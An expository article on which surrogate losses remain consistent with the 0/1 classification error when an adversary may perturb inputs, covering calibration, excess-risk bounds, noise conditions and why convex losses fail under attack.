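# Surrogate losses that are consistent with the adversarial 0/1 loss

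## The 0/1 loss, its surrogates and the adversary

A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as spam or not spam for an e-mail. The obvious measure of its quality is the classification error, the share of inputs it puts in the wrong class. Training algorithms almost always minimise a smoother quantity instead, called a surrogate loss, on the expectation that mistakes become rarer as the surrogate falls. A well-developed theory supports this expectation for ordinary data, but adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered very slightly to cause a wrong prediction, put it in doubt. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex surrogate loss, the kind most machine learning relies on, keeps its general guarantee once an adversary may perturb the inputs. Later work has established which losses do keep it and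 under what conditions convex losses still work.

### Scores, margins and mistakes

Most of the theory concerns two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. The model is a score function f that maps an input x to a real number, whose sign is the predicted label. The margin is the product y·f(x), so a score of 3 has margin 3 if the true label is +1 and margin −3 if it is −1. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a large positive margin means that the score is far from zero, where the predicted label changes.

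The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over the data distribution is the classification error:

$$R(f)=\Pr[\,y=+1,\ f(x)\le 0\,]+\Pr[\,y=-1,\ f(x)>0\,].$$

A score of exactly 0 counts here as a prediction of −1, as in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023). Some papers instead count a zero score as a mistake for both labels. Meunier and colleagues warn that this difference can lead to inaccurate results about surrogates.

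Modern models learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This procedure does not work on the 0/1 loss. Suppose a rule predicts +1 whenever x exceeds a threshold. A small change in the threshold usually moves no training example to the other side, so the error stays the same. A larger change moves one example across, and the error jumps by 1/n for a sample of n examples. Frank (2025) observes in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the derivative is zero wherever it exists, so first-order descent methods cannot optimise the error.

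Searching for the best classifier without gradients runs into a different obstacle, computational hardness. Halfspaces are rules that split the input space with one flat boundary. Ben-David, Eiron and Long, in *On the Difficulty of Approximately Maximizing Agreements*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace whose number of correct predictions is within about 0.7 per cent of the best possible. They proved similar results for balls, axis-aligned boxes and monomials (a monomial is an "and" of several true-or-false features). Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, made the gap between the best possible accuracy and what can be found efficiently about as wide as it can be. They proved that even when some monomial fits 99 per cent of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits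 51 per cent, although a constant guess already fits 50 per cent.

These are worst-case results that apply only to algorithms that must return a halfspace, and real data may be easier to learn from. For algorithms that may return any classifier, the evidence of hardness rests on cryptographic and average-case assumptions, according to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015). Still, nobody has a general method for minimising the 0/1 loss directly, and practitioners settled on surrogates long ago.

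### Surrogate losses

A surrogate loss φ is a continuous, non-increasing function of the margin α = y·f(x) that tends to 0 as α grows. The surrogate risk of f is the average of φ(y·f(x)) over the data. Six losses recur in the literature on adversarial consistency. The table gives their values for a wrong, an undecided and a right prediction, with ρ = 1 for the ρ-margin loss and τ = 1 for the shifted sigmoid.

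| Loss | φ(α) | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 loss, for comparison | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | 1 | 1 or 0, by label | 0 | no |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − α) | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−α)) | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.313 | yes |
| Exponential | exp(−α) | 2.718 | 1 | 0.368 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(α)) | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.269 | no |
| ρ-margin | min(1, max(0, 1 − α/ρ)) | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
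| Shifted sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.5 | no |

Support vector machines use the hinge loss, the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, and logistic regression uses the logistic loss. With more than two classes, the logistic loss becomes the cross-entropy, the standard choice for neural networks. All three losses are convex, so if the score is linear in the parameters, the training problem is convex too and every local minimum is global. However, they grow without limit on badly wrong predictions. At margin −10 the hinge loss is 11 and the exponential loss about 22,000, while the sigmoid, the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid never exceed 1. These bounded losses are closer to the 0/1 loss in that respect, but they are harder to optimise because their gradient is zero or close to zero far from the boundary.

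The ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid also both assign a barely correct prediction almost the same loss as an undecided one, because the ρ-margin loss reaches 0 only at α = ρ and the shifted sigmoid falls to one half only at α = τ.

Textbooks usually introduce surrogates as upper bounds on the 0/1 loss. The hinge, exponential and ρ-margin losses are upper bounds, but the logistic loss is only 0.693 at margin 0, so *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) takes the logarithm to base 2, which raises that value to 1. This is the same as dividing the loss by φ(0), which turns every loss in the table into an upper bound. Because φ never increases, φ(α) is at least φ(0) at every margin of 0 or less, so φ(α)/φ(0) is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. The error is therefore never more than the surrogate risk divided by φ(0).

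### The adversary

In the adversarial setting, an adversary changes each input before the classifier sees it. The standard threat model assumes that the adversary knows the classifier and the true label, and may replace x with any x′ within distance ε in some fixed norm. The adversary has no other limits, so it has unlimited computing power and x′ need not resemble anything in the data. For images, a common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the adversary change every pixel by up to ε.

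An input now counts as a mistake if any point within reach gets the wrong label. The adversarial 0/1 risk is the probability of that event:

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f)=\Pr[\,y=+1,\ f(x')\le 0\ \text{for some}\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\,]+\Pr[\,y=-1,\ f(x')>0\ \text{for some}\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\,].$$

The adversarial surrogate risk puts φ in the place of the 0/1 loss and averages the largest value within reach:

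$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\phi}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(y\,f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Since φ is continuous and non-increasing, the largest surrogate loss the adversary can cause is φ at the lowest margin it can reach. For a linear score w·x, the lowest margin is the original margin minus ε times the norm of w, measured in the dual of the perturbation norm. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, use this fact to turn robust learning of halfspaces into a problem about margins. Finding the most robust halfspace exactly remains intractable, so they allow a perturbation radius slightly below ε and an error slightly above the best. The running time of their algorithm still grows exponentially in the inverse square of the radius.

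Suppose, for example, that three inputs on the real line are equally likely: −2 with label −1, 0.5 with label +1, and 3 with label +1. The adversary may move each by up to ε = 1. Without an adversary, the score f(x) = x classifies all three correctly and has a hinge risk of 1/6. The adversary moves −2 to −1, 0.5 to −0.5 and 3 to 2, which leaves margins of 1, −0.5 and 2. One of the three inputs is now misclassified, so the adversarial 0/1 risk is 1/3. The hinge losses are 0, 1.5 and 0, so the adversarial hinge risk is 1/2.

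The score g(x) = x + 0.75 instead has its boundary halfway between −2 and 0.5. The adversary makes the same moves, but the margins are now 0.25, 0.25 and 2.75, all positive, so the adversarial 0/1 risk is 0. The hinge losses are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, which again gives an adversarial hinge risk of 0.5. Two models with the same surrogate risk can thus have different adversarial 0/1 risks. Further training would separate their surrogate risks in this case, because multiplying g by 4 reduces its adversarial hinge risk to 0, while no multiple of f has an adversarial hinge risk below 1/3.

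### Adversarial training

Minimising the adversarial surrogate risk is what practitioners mean by adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

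Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the perturbation and L for the surrogate loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it.

In practice, training alternates between perturbing the inputs and updating θ. For each training example, the algorithm picks a random starting point within ε of the input. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, using the sign of the gradient with respect to the input, and projects the result back into the ε-ball if the step has left it. Repeating this step several times is called projected gradient descent. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input and updates θ as in ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method, a variant that needs less computation, takes a single step of length ε.

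Ideally, the outer minimisation and the inner maximisation would both use the 0/1 loss. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) describe this problem as a zero-sum game in which the model aims to lower the classification error and the adversary aims to raise it. Adversarial training replaces the 0/1 loss with the surrogate for both players. Robey and colleagues object especially to the replacement on the adversary's side, since the perturbation with the largest surrogate loss need not cause a mistake. Even if the inner maximisation were perfect, it would still be unclear whether the outer minimisation leads to a model with few adversarial mistakes.

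### What an upper bound is worth

The inequality between error and surrogate holds at every point the adversary can reach, so the adversarial 0/1 risk is at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0). This bound is enough for consistency when some classifier makes no adversarial mistakes. Let such a classifier output a constant score c on one side of its boundary and −c on the other. Every worst-case margin is then c, and the surrogate risk falls to 0 as c grows. The lowest surrogate risk is therefore 0, and any model that approaches it must also have an adversarial error that approaches 0. Mądry and colleagues rely on this case for their guarantee that a model whose adversarial loss nearly vanishes is robust to every attack the threat model allows.

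Their experiments did not reach vanishing loss on harder data. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network kept an accuracy of more than 89 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46 per cent on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A perfectly robust classifier for CIFAR-10 may still be possible, but a guarantee for vanishing loss was of little use for the network they trained.

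The inequality is much less informative when the lowest achievable error is above 0. Suppose that all the data sit at a single point and carry the label +1 with probability 0.6. Predicting +1 gives an error of 0.4, the lowest possible, and predicting −1 gives 0.6. The lowest hinge risk is 0.8, at a score of 1. At that risk, the inequality implies only that the error is at most 0.8, which holds for both predictions. Minimizing the hinge risk still gives the right prediction here, but only because the minimum lies at a positive score, which the inequality does not imply.

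An adversary can create the same situation from noiseless data. If ε is raised to 1.5 in the example with three inputs on the line, the adversary can move both −2 and 0.5 to −0.75. Whatever label a classifier gives that point, it is wrong for one of the two inputs, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 1/3. Every score function has an adversarial hinge risk of at least 2/3, because the two hinge losses at the shared point add up to at least 2. The constant score 1 attains both minima. The score g(x) = x + 0.75, which was perfect at ε = 1, now fails on two of the three inputs. The inequality still allows an error of up to 2/3 at the lowest possible hinge risk, so we cannot conclude from this upper bound that training will end near the constant score rather than near a classifier with twice the error.

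A useful guarantee must compare each risk with its own lowest possible value. A surrogate loss is consistent if, whenever a sequence of score functions brings the surrogate risk towards its lowest possible value, the error also approaches its lowest possible value. On clean data, all six losses in the table are consistent.

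## Consistency and calibration on clean data

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) separates three reasons why a trained classifier may fall short of the lowest possible error: the sample is finite, the model can express only some functions, and training minimises a surrogate instead of the 0/1 loss. Consistency concerns only the surrogate, so its definition uses averages over the whole data distribution and lets f be any measurable function.

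Let R\* be the lowest classification error that any such function can reach, and R_φ\* the lowest surrogate risk. A minimising sequence of a risk is a sequence of score functions f₁, f₂, … whose risk approaches the lowest value. In these terms, consistency requires every minimising sequence of R_φ to be one of R as well:

$$R_\phi(f_n)\to R_\phi^*\quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_n)\to R^*.$$

Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, calls a loss φ consistent for a distribution if the implication holds on that distribution, and simply consistent if it holds on every distribution.

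Consistency for a single distribution is often easy to obtain. If the labels contain no noise, the upper bound R(f) ≤ R_φ(f)/φ(0) implies it for every loss with φ(0) > 0. It is harder to obtain when the labels are noisy, and nobody knows in advance how noisy a new data set will be, so most of the theory requires consistency for all distributions.

### One input at a time

Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the label +1. If 80 per cent of the e-mails with a certain set of features are spam, and spam is the class +1, then η = 0.8 for those features. A score α at such an input causes an expected 0/1 loss of

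$$C(\eta,\alpha)=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } \alpha\le 0\\ 1-\eta & \text{if } \alpha>0,\end{cases}$$

whose lowest value is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The expected surrogate loss is the conditional risk,

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha),\qquad C_\phi^*(\eta)=\inf_\alpha C_\phi(\eta,\alpha).$$

The surrogate risk of f is the average of C_φ(η(x), f(x)) over the inputs. Because f may be any measurable function, its score at one input does not constrain its score at another, so we can minimise the risk by solving a separate one-dimensional problem at each x. The lowest surrogate risk R_φ\* is then the average of C_φ\*(η(x)). The best scores at the individual inputs must also form a measurable function, and Frank shows that this is possible by proving that the smallest minimising score never decreases as η grows.

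For the hinge loss at η = 0.8, the conditional risk is 1 − 0.6α for scores α between −1 and 1. It falls from 1.6 at α = −1 to 1 at α = 0 and 0.4 at α = 1, then rises to 0.6 at α = 2. The minimum is at a positive score, which is the correct sign because predicting +1 is wrong for only 20 per cent of these inputs.

### Three equivalent conditions

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the following conditions on φ are equivalent on clean data:

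1. φ is consistent.
2. For every η, every sequence of scores that brings C_φ(η, ·) to its lowest value also brings C(η, ·) to its lowest value.
3. For every distribution, every exact minimiser of R_φ is a minimiser of R, where minimisers may take the values +∞ and −∞.

The literature on clean data calls the pointwise condition calibration. Consistency implies calibration because a distribution may put all its mass on a single input, and the risk then equals the conditional risk at that input.

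For the converse, suppose that R_φ(f_n) approaches R_φ\*. The gap between C_φ(η(x), f_n(x)) and C_φ\*(η(x)) is never negative and its average tends to 0, so along some subsequence the gap tends to 0 at almost every x. By the pointwise condition, the predicted label at almost every x is then eventually optimal along this subsequence. Since the 0/1 loss never exceeds 1, the average error along the subsequence converges to R\*. The same argument applies to any subsequence of the original sequence, so the error of the whole sequence approaches R\*.

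Exact minimisers are easier to study than sequences, but some exist only if infinite scores are allowed. For example, at an input that always has the label +1, the conditional risk of the exponential loss is exp(−α), which keeps falling as α grows and has no minimum among the real numbers. If only finite scores were allowed, condition 3 would hold vacuously for such a distribution, because there would be no minimiser to check. For η strictly between 0 and 1, the exponential loss has a finite minimiser, ½ log(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.69 at η = 0.8 and 2.30 at η = 0.99.

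With the sigmoid loss, the minimising score is usually infinite. The loss values at α and −α add up to 1, so the conditional risk equals (1 − η) + (2η − 1)φ(α). When η is above one half, raising the score always lowers this risk, so no finite score minimises it. If +∞ and −∞ are allowed as scores, every minimising sequence of scores has a limit point that is an exact minimiser, so the third condition can replace the first. This replacement fails under attack because exact minimisers no longer determine whether a loss is consistent.

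### The theorem for convex losses

Bartlett and colleagues show that a convex loss φ is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

To see why the condition suffices, consider an input with η above one half. The slope of the conditional risk at score 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative, so a small positive score has a conditional risk below φ(0). The conditional risk is also convex in α, so it lies on or above its tangent at 0, and every negative score has a conditional risk above φ(0). Any sequence of scores whose conditional risks approach the infimum must therefore eventually be positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers η below one half.

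The hinge loss has slope −1 at 0, so it is consistent. Its corner is at margin 1, where it doesn't affect consistency. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 at 0 and the exponential loss has slope −1, so both are also consistent.

A corner at 0 is another matter. Bartlett and colleagues give the example

$$\phi(\alpha)=\begin{cases}e^{-2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha\le 0\\ e^{-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha>0,\end{cases}$$

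which is strictly convex and decreasing, with slope −2 just to the left of 0 and −1 just to the right. Raising the score from 0 to a small positive δ lowers the loss on the positive examples by about ηδ but raises the loss on the negative ones by about 2(1 − η)δ. The move pays only if η exceeds 2/3. By symmetry, a small negative score pays only if η is below 1/3. For every η in between, the best score is exactly 0.

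At η = 0.6, for instance, the conditional risk is 1 at score 0, about 1.031 at 0.1 and 1.095 at −0.1. A score of 0 counts as a prediction of −1, so the minimiser has an error of 0.6, although 0.4 is possible. A different rule for ties would not fix this, because the conditional risk at the score −1/n also approaches 1 as n grows, and these negative scores predict −1 under any rule.

The perceptron loss max(0, −α), which is the hinge loss moved one unit to the left, fails more completely. The constant score 0 has a surrogate risk of 0 on every distribution, so a minimiser of this risk need not depend on the labels. Squaring the perceptron loss removes the corner, but the slope at 0 becomes 0 instead of negative, and the constant score 0 is still optimal.

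### A criterion that covers non-convex losses

The sigmoid and ρ-margin losses are not convex, so their slopes at 0 don't determine how they behave at distant scores and can't establish whether they are consistent. Frank's 2025 paper gives a criterion that applies to all the losses considered here. A loss φ is consistent exactly when C_φ\*(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2. Since φ(0) is the conditional risk of score 0 at every η, some score must have lower conditional risk than score 0 whenever one label is more likely than the other. Frank found no earlier statement of this criterion, which is surprising given the large literature on the subject.

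To prove this, suppose that φ is consistent and that C_φ\*(η) = φ(0) for some η, so that 0 is an optimal score at η. Swapping the two labels replaces η with 1 − η and α with −α but leaves the conditional risk unchanged, so 0 is also an optimal score at 1 − η. Since a score of 0 corresponds to the prediction −1, consistency requires −1 to be an optimal prediction at both η and 1 − η. Therefore neither η nor 1 − η can exceed 1/2, so η = 1/2.

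In the other direction, suppose η is above one half and let α\* be a minimiser, possibly infinite, with conditional risk below φ(0). Then one of φ(α\*) and φ(−α\*) is below φ(0), and the other is at least φ(0) because φ is non-increasing. If φ(−α\*) were the smaller, the higher loss would fall on the more common label, and changing the sign of α\* would lower the conditional risk. So φ(α\*) is the smaller, which means α\* is positive.

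The table applies the criterion to the six losses, again with ρ = 1 and τ = 1, and to the exponential loss with a corner at 0.

| Loss | φ(0) | C_φ\*(0.8) | C_φ\*(0.6) | C_φ\*(0.5) | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | yes |
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.673 | 0.693 | yes |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.8 | 0.980 | 1 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |
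| Shifted sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | yes |
| Exponential with corner | 1 | 0.952 | 1 | 1 | no |

For the hinge loss, C_φ\*(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η), which is below 1 except at η = 1/2. For the logistic loss, the best score is log(η/(1 − η)), and C_φ\*(η) is the entropy −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), which reaches its maximum of log 2 only at η = 1/2. The exponential loss with a corner meets the requirement at η = 0.8 but not at η = 0.6.

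The criterion imposes no condition at η = 1/2, because both predictions are wrong half the time. Only the ρ-margin loss and the shifted sigmoid have a minimal conditional risk below φ(0) at this point, and this gives them no extra consistency on clean data.

### How excess surrogate risk limits excess error

Consistency is a statement about limits. Training stops at some point, with a surrogate risk that is still above R_φ\*, and one would like to know how far the error can then be above R\*. Bartlett and colleagues answer this with a function Ψ, the Ψ-transform of the loss, which satisfies

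$$\Psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\le R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

for every f and every distribution.

The derivation again starts from a single input. If f predicts the less likely label at x, its expected 0/1 loss there exceeds the lowest possible by θ = |2η(x) − 1|. At η = 0.8, for example, the error is 0.8 instead of 0.2, an excess of 0.6. The next step is to find the least surrogate loss that such a wrong prediction can have. For a convex φ it is φ(0). To see this, take η above one half and a score α ≤ 0. Since φ(α) is at least φ(−α), giving both labels equal weight can only lower the conditional risk, and by convexity the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0). A wrong prediction therefore raises the conditional risk above its minimum by at least

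$$\Psi(\theta)=\phi(0)-C_\phi^*\!\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

For a fixed score, the conditional risk is linear in η. C_φ\* is the infimum of these linear functions over all scores, so it is concave, and Ψ is therefore convex. By Jensen's inequality, Ψ of an average is at most the average of Ψ, which extends the bound from a single input to the whole distribution.

The formula also holds for the sigmoid, because the argument uses convexity only to get C_φ\*(1/2) = φ(0), which is also true of the sigmoid. For other losses, Bartlett and colleagues compute the least excess loss of a wrong prediction at each η and take Ψ to be the largest convex function below it. They also show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. For every θ, there is a distribution on at most two inputs and a score function with excess error θ whose excess surrogate risk is as close to Ψ(θ)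 as desired. A loss is consistent exactly when Ψ(θ) is positive for every θ above 0, so every consistent loss on clean data has a bound that holds for all distributions.

**Hinge loss.** With C_φ\*(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η), the transform is Ψ(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ. The excess error is therefore at most the excess hinge risk, so a model within 0.01 of the lowest hinge risk is within 0.01 of the lowest error. In the earlier example of a single point with η = 0.6, the lowest hinge risk is 0.8, and the plain upper bound allowed either prediction at that risk. Predicting −1 has an excess error of 0.2, so by the Ψ-bound its hinge risk is at least 1, and any model with a lower hinge risk must predict +1.

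For the squared hinge loss φ(α) = max(0, 1 − α)², the best score is 2η − 1 and C_φ\*(η) = 4η(1 − η). Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives 1 − θ², so Ψ(θ) = θ², and the excess error is at most the square root of the excess surrogate risk. For example, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.1. Reducing this bound by a factor of 10 requires reducing the excess surrogate risk by a factor of 100.

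The slow rate comes from inputs where η is close to 1/2. At η = 0.55, the squared hinge loss has its minimum at a score of 0.1, where the conditional risk is 0.99. Moving the score to 0 raises the conditional risk by only 0.01, but it changes the prediction and raises the error by 0.1, the most the bound allows. The hinge loss at the same input has its minimum at a score of 1, and moving the score to 0 raises its conditional risk by 0.1.

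The difference extends beyond these two losses. According to Frank, Frongillo and Waggoner showed in 2021 that every consistent piecewise linear loss has a linear bound, whereas convex losses that are Lipschitz and locally strictly convex achieve a square-root rate at best. The exponential loss, with Ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), also behaves like θ²/2 for small θ.

The bound alone does not justify preferring the hinge loss, because it converts excess surrogate risk into excess error but does not show how much data a learner needs to make the surrogate risk small. Bartlett and colleagues find that curvature in the loss can make the trained model's surrogate risk converge faster as the sample grows. This faster convergence can partly offset the weaker conversion bound of a curved loss.

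### Massart's noise condition

If near-ties cause the square root, a distribution without them should allow a better rate. Massart's noise condition excludes them by requiring a constant m > 0 such that |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ m for almost every input. With m = 0.1, the more likely label always has a probability of at least 0.6. Frank proves that under this condition

$$R(f)-R^*\le\frac{R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*}{\phi(0)-C_\phi^*(1/2-m)},$$

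provided that the denominator is positive, as it is for every consistent loss. For the squared hinge loss the denominator is 4m². The bound is linear, with a factor of 25 at m = 0.1.

A step in the low-noise analysis by Bartlett and colleagues gives a sharper factor for convex losses. Since Ψ is convex and Ψ(0) = 0, the ratio Ψ(θ)/θ never decreases as θ grows. Under Massart's condition, every wrong prediction has θ ≥ 2m, so its excess error is at most 2m/Ψ(2m) times its excess surrogate loss. For the squared hinge loss, this factor is 1/(2m), or 5 at m = 0.1. The table compares the bounds on the excess error.

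| Excess surrogate risk | Hinge, any distribution | Squared hinge, any distribution | Squared hinge, m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The noise condition starts to help once the excess surrogate risk is below 0.04, which is the least that a wrong prediction at η = 0.6 can add to the conditional risk. As m shrinks, the factor 1/(2m) grows without limit and the advantage disappears. When m = 1/2, the labels contain no noise and the factor becomes 1/φ(0), as in the plain upper bound.

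Frank's version has a larger constant, but it also covers m = 0 for losses with C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0), so these losses have a linear bound on every distribution. For the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, the factor is 1/(0.731 − 0.5), or about 4.3. Frank later extends this version to adversarial risks.

Massart's condition fails when η varies continuously from below one half to above it and the data cover the whole range, because some inputs are then near-ties. A milder condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, allows near-ties but requires the probability that η(x) lies within t of one half, without being equal to it, to be at most a constant times t^β. Bartlett and colleagues prove a bound that improves with β. For the squared hinge loss, it limits the excess error to a constant times the excess surrogate risk raised to the power (1 + β)/(2 + β). The exponent is 1/2 at β = 0, where the condition excludes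 nothing, and approaches 1 as β grows. The learner does not need to know β, since the training procedure does not depend on it.

For example, suppose x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and η(x) = x. Then η(x) is within t of 1/2 with probability 2t, so β = 1 and the exponent is 2/3. Suppose a model has the best score everywhere except within 0.05 of x = 1/2, where its score is almost 0 but has the wrong sign. Its excess squared hinge risk is about 0.00033 and its excess error is 0.005. The square-root bound allows an excess error of up to 0.018.

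## Why convex losses fail under attack

On clean data, an input with η = 1/2 does not harm consistency, because either prediction is wrong half the time. But if an adversary can reach scores of both signs from that input, it can pick the wrong sign for whichever label the input has, so the classifier is always wrong there. Low adversarial error therefore requires the classifier to predict a single label throughout the neighbourhood of such an input, which convex losses do not enforce.

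### Two classes on one ball

Frank and Niles-Weed give the clearest example, adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Two classes are equally likely, and the inputs of both are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius R around the origin. The adversary can move any input by up to ε = 2R, which is enough to reach any other point in the ball.

The adversary can leave every input in place, so the adversarial risks are never lower than the clean ones. Since η = 1/2 everywhere, the lowest clean error is 1/2, and the lowest clean surrogate risk is C_φ\*(1/2), which equals φ(0) for every convex loss. The constant score 0 achieves both values even under attack, because moving an input does not change its score. So the lowest adversarial error is 1/2 and the lowest adversarial surrogate risk is φ(0).

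Now consider the score functions

$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}\ \ \,1/n & \text{if } x=0\\ -1/n & \text{if } x\ne 0.\end{cases}$$

The adversary moves each input labelled +1 to a point other than the centre, where the score is −1/n, and each input labelled −1 to the centre, where the score is 1/n. The margin is −1/n in both cases, so every input is misclassified and the adversarial error is 1 for every n. The adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) because φ is continuous.

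| n | Adversarial hinge risk | Adversarial logistic risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.313 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.744 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1.001 | 0.694 | 1 |
| Lowest possible value | 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 |

So f_n is a minimising sequence of the surrogate risk, but its error under attack is always twice the lowest possible. Without an adversary, the same functions would be optimal, since the centre has probability 0 and they predict −1 everywhere else.

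The failure occurs because a tiny change in score across 0 flips the 0/1 loss but barely changes the surrogate loss. At n = 100, moving from a score of 1/n to −1/n changes the logistic loss by 0.01 and the 0/1 loss by 1. With scores further from 0, a mixture of signs would incur a large surrogate loss, but the logistic loss penalises such scores on tied inputs. For example, the constant score 1 has an adversarial logistic risk of 0.813 and an error of 1/2, while f₁₀₀ has a lower logistic risk of 0.698 but an error of 1.

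A smaller radius also works. Frank uses a ball of radius ε, which is enough because the adversary only has to reach the centre. In the original version by Meunier and colleagues, all the data are at a single input that has either label with equal probability. The score is −1/n at that input and 1/n everywhere else, and the example works for every ε above 0.

### Minimisers and minimising sequences

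On clean data, a loss is consistent exactly when every exact minimiser of its risk also minimises the error. Applied to the ball, this test would wrongly pass the logistic loss. Let m be the lowest and M the highest score within reach of an input. The expected worst-case loss there is

$$\tfrac12\phi(m)+\tfrac12\phi(-M)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\phi(m)+\tfrac12\phi(-m)\ \ge\ \phi(0).$$

For the logistic loss, both inequalities are equalities only if m = M = 0, so the constant function 0 is the only exact minimiser on the ball. It also has the lowest adversarial error.

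The functions f_n converge uniformly to this minimiser, and their surrogate risk converges to the minimiser's. Every f_n has error 1, although the minimiser has error 1/2. Iterative training stops at some function along a sequence, so a property that only the limit has guarantees little about the trained function.

The argument also depends on how the 0/1 loss treats a score of 0. Meunier and colleagues show that if a score of 0 counted as a mistake for both labels, every convex loss would fail even without an adversary. For a single input with equally likely labels, the score 0 minimises any convex surrogate, but its error would be 1 instead of 1/2. That failure would come from the convention. The ball example does not have this problem because the scores of f_n are never 0.

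### Adversarial calibration

To find out which losses fail in this way, Meunier and colleagues extend calibration to the adversarial setting. For an input x that has the label +1 with probability η, they define

$$C_\phi^{\varepsilon}(x,\eta,f)=\eta\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x')\big)+(1-\eta)\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(-f(x')\big).$$

The two suprema are separate, so the adversary can use one point against the label +1 and another against −1. The quantity therefore depends on the scores in the whole ε-ball, whereas the clean conditional risk depends on a single score. The quantity's lowest value over all f is still the clean value C_φ\*(η), because when f is constant on the ball, every point the adversary can choose has the same score.

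A loss is adversarially calibrated at radius ε if, for every x and η and every tolerance ξ > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any f that brings C_φ^ε within δ of its lowest value also brings the corresponding 0/1 quantity within ξ of its lowest value. As on clean data, calibration is necessary for consistency, because all the data may share a single input.

Meunier and colleagues prove that an adversarially calibrated loss must meet two requirements:

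1. The loss is calibrated on clean data.
2. The score 0 does not minimise the symmetrised loss ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α).

The converse also holds for non-increasing losses that are strictly decreasing near 0. The second requirement is the same as C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0). This condition does not depend on the radius ε, so a loss that fails at one radius fails at all of them.

For η different from 1/2, clean calibration is enough, because if f is close to optimal on the ball, it is close to optimal at each point in it. So f has the correct sign throughout the ball, and the adversary cannot cause an extra mistake.

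For η = 1/2, suppose that f has a negative score a at one point of the ball and a positive score b at another. The adversary can then force an expected loss of at least

$$\tfrac12\phi(a)+\tfrac12\phi(-b)=\Big[\tfrac12\phi(b)+\tfrac12\phi(-b)\Big]+\tfrac12\big(\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big).$$

The bracket is at least C_φ\*(1/2), and the last term is the extra loss from having both signs within reach. If f is close to optimal, a and b must both be close to minimising the symmetrised loss. When 0 is not a minimiser, a and b are therefore bounded away from 0, so the extra loss stays above some positive constant, which contradicts f being close to optimal. When 0 is a minimiser, a and b can both approach 0 and the extra loss vanishes. For the logistic loss with a = −1/n and b = 1/n, it is 1/(2n).

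### Why the sigmoid fails too

A convex loss fails the second requirement because its symmetrised loss is never below φ(0). Therefore, no convex loss can be adversarially calibrated or adversarially consistent.

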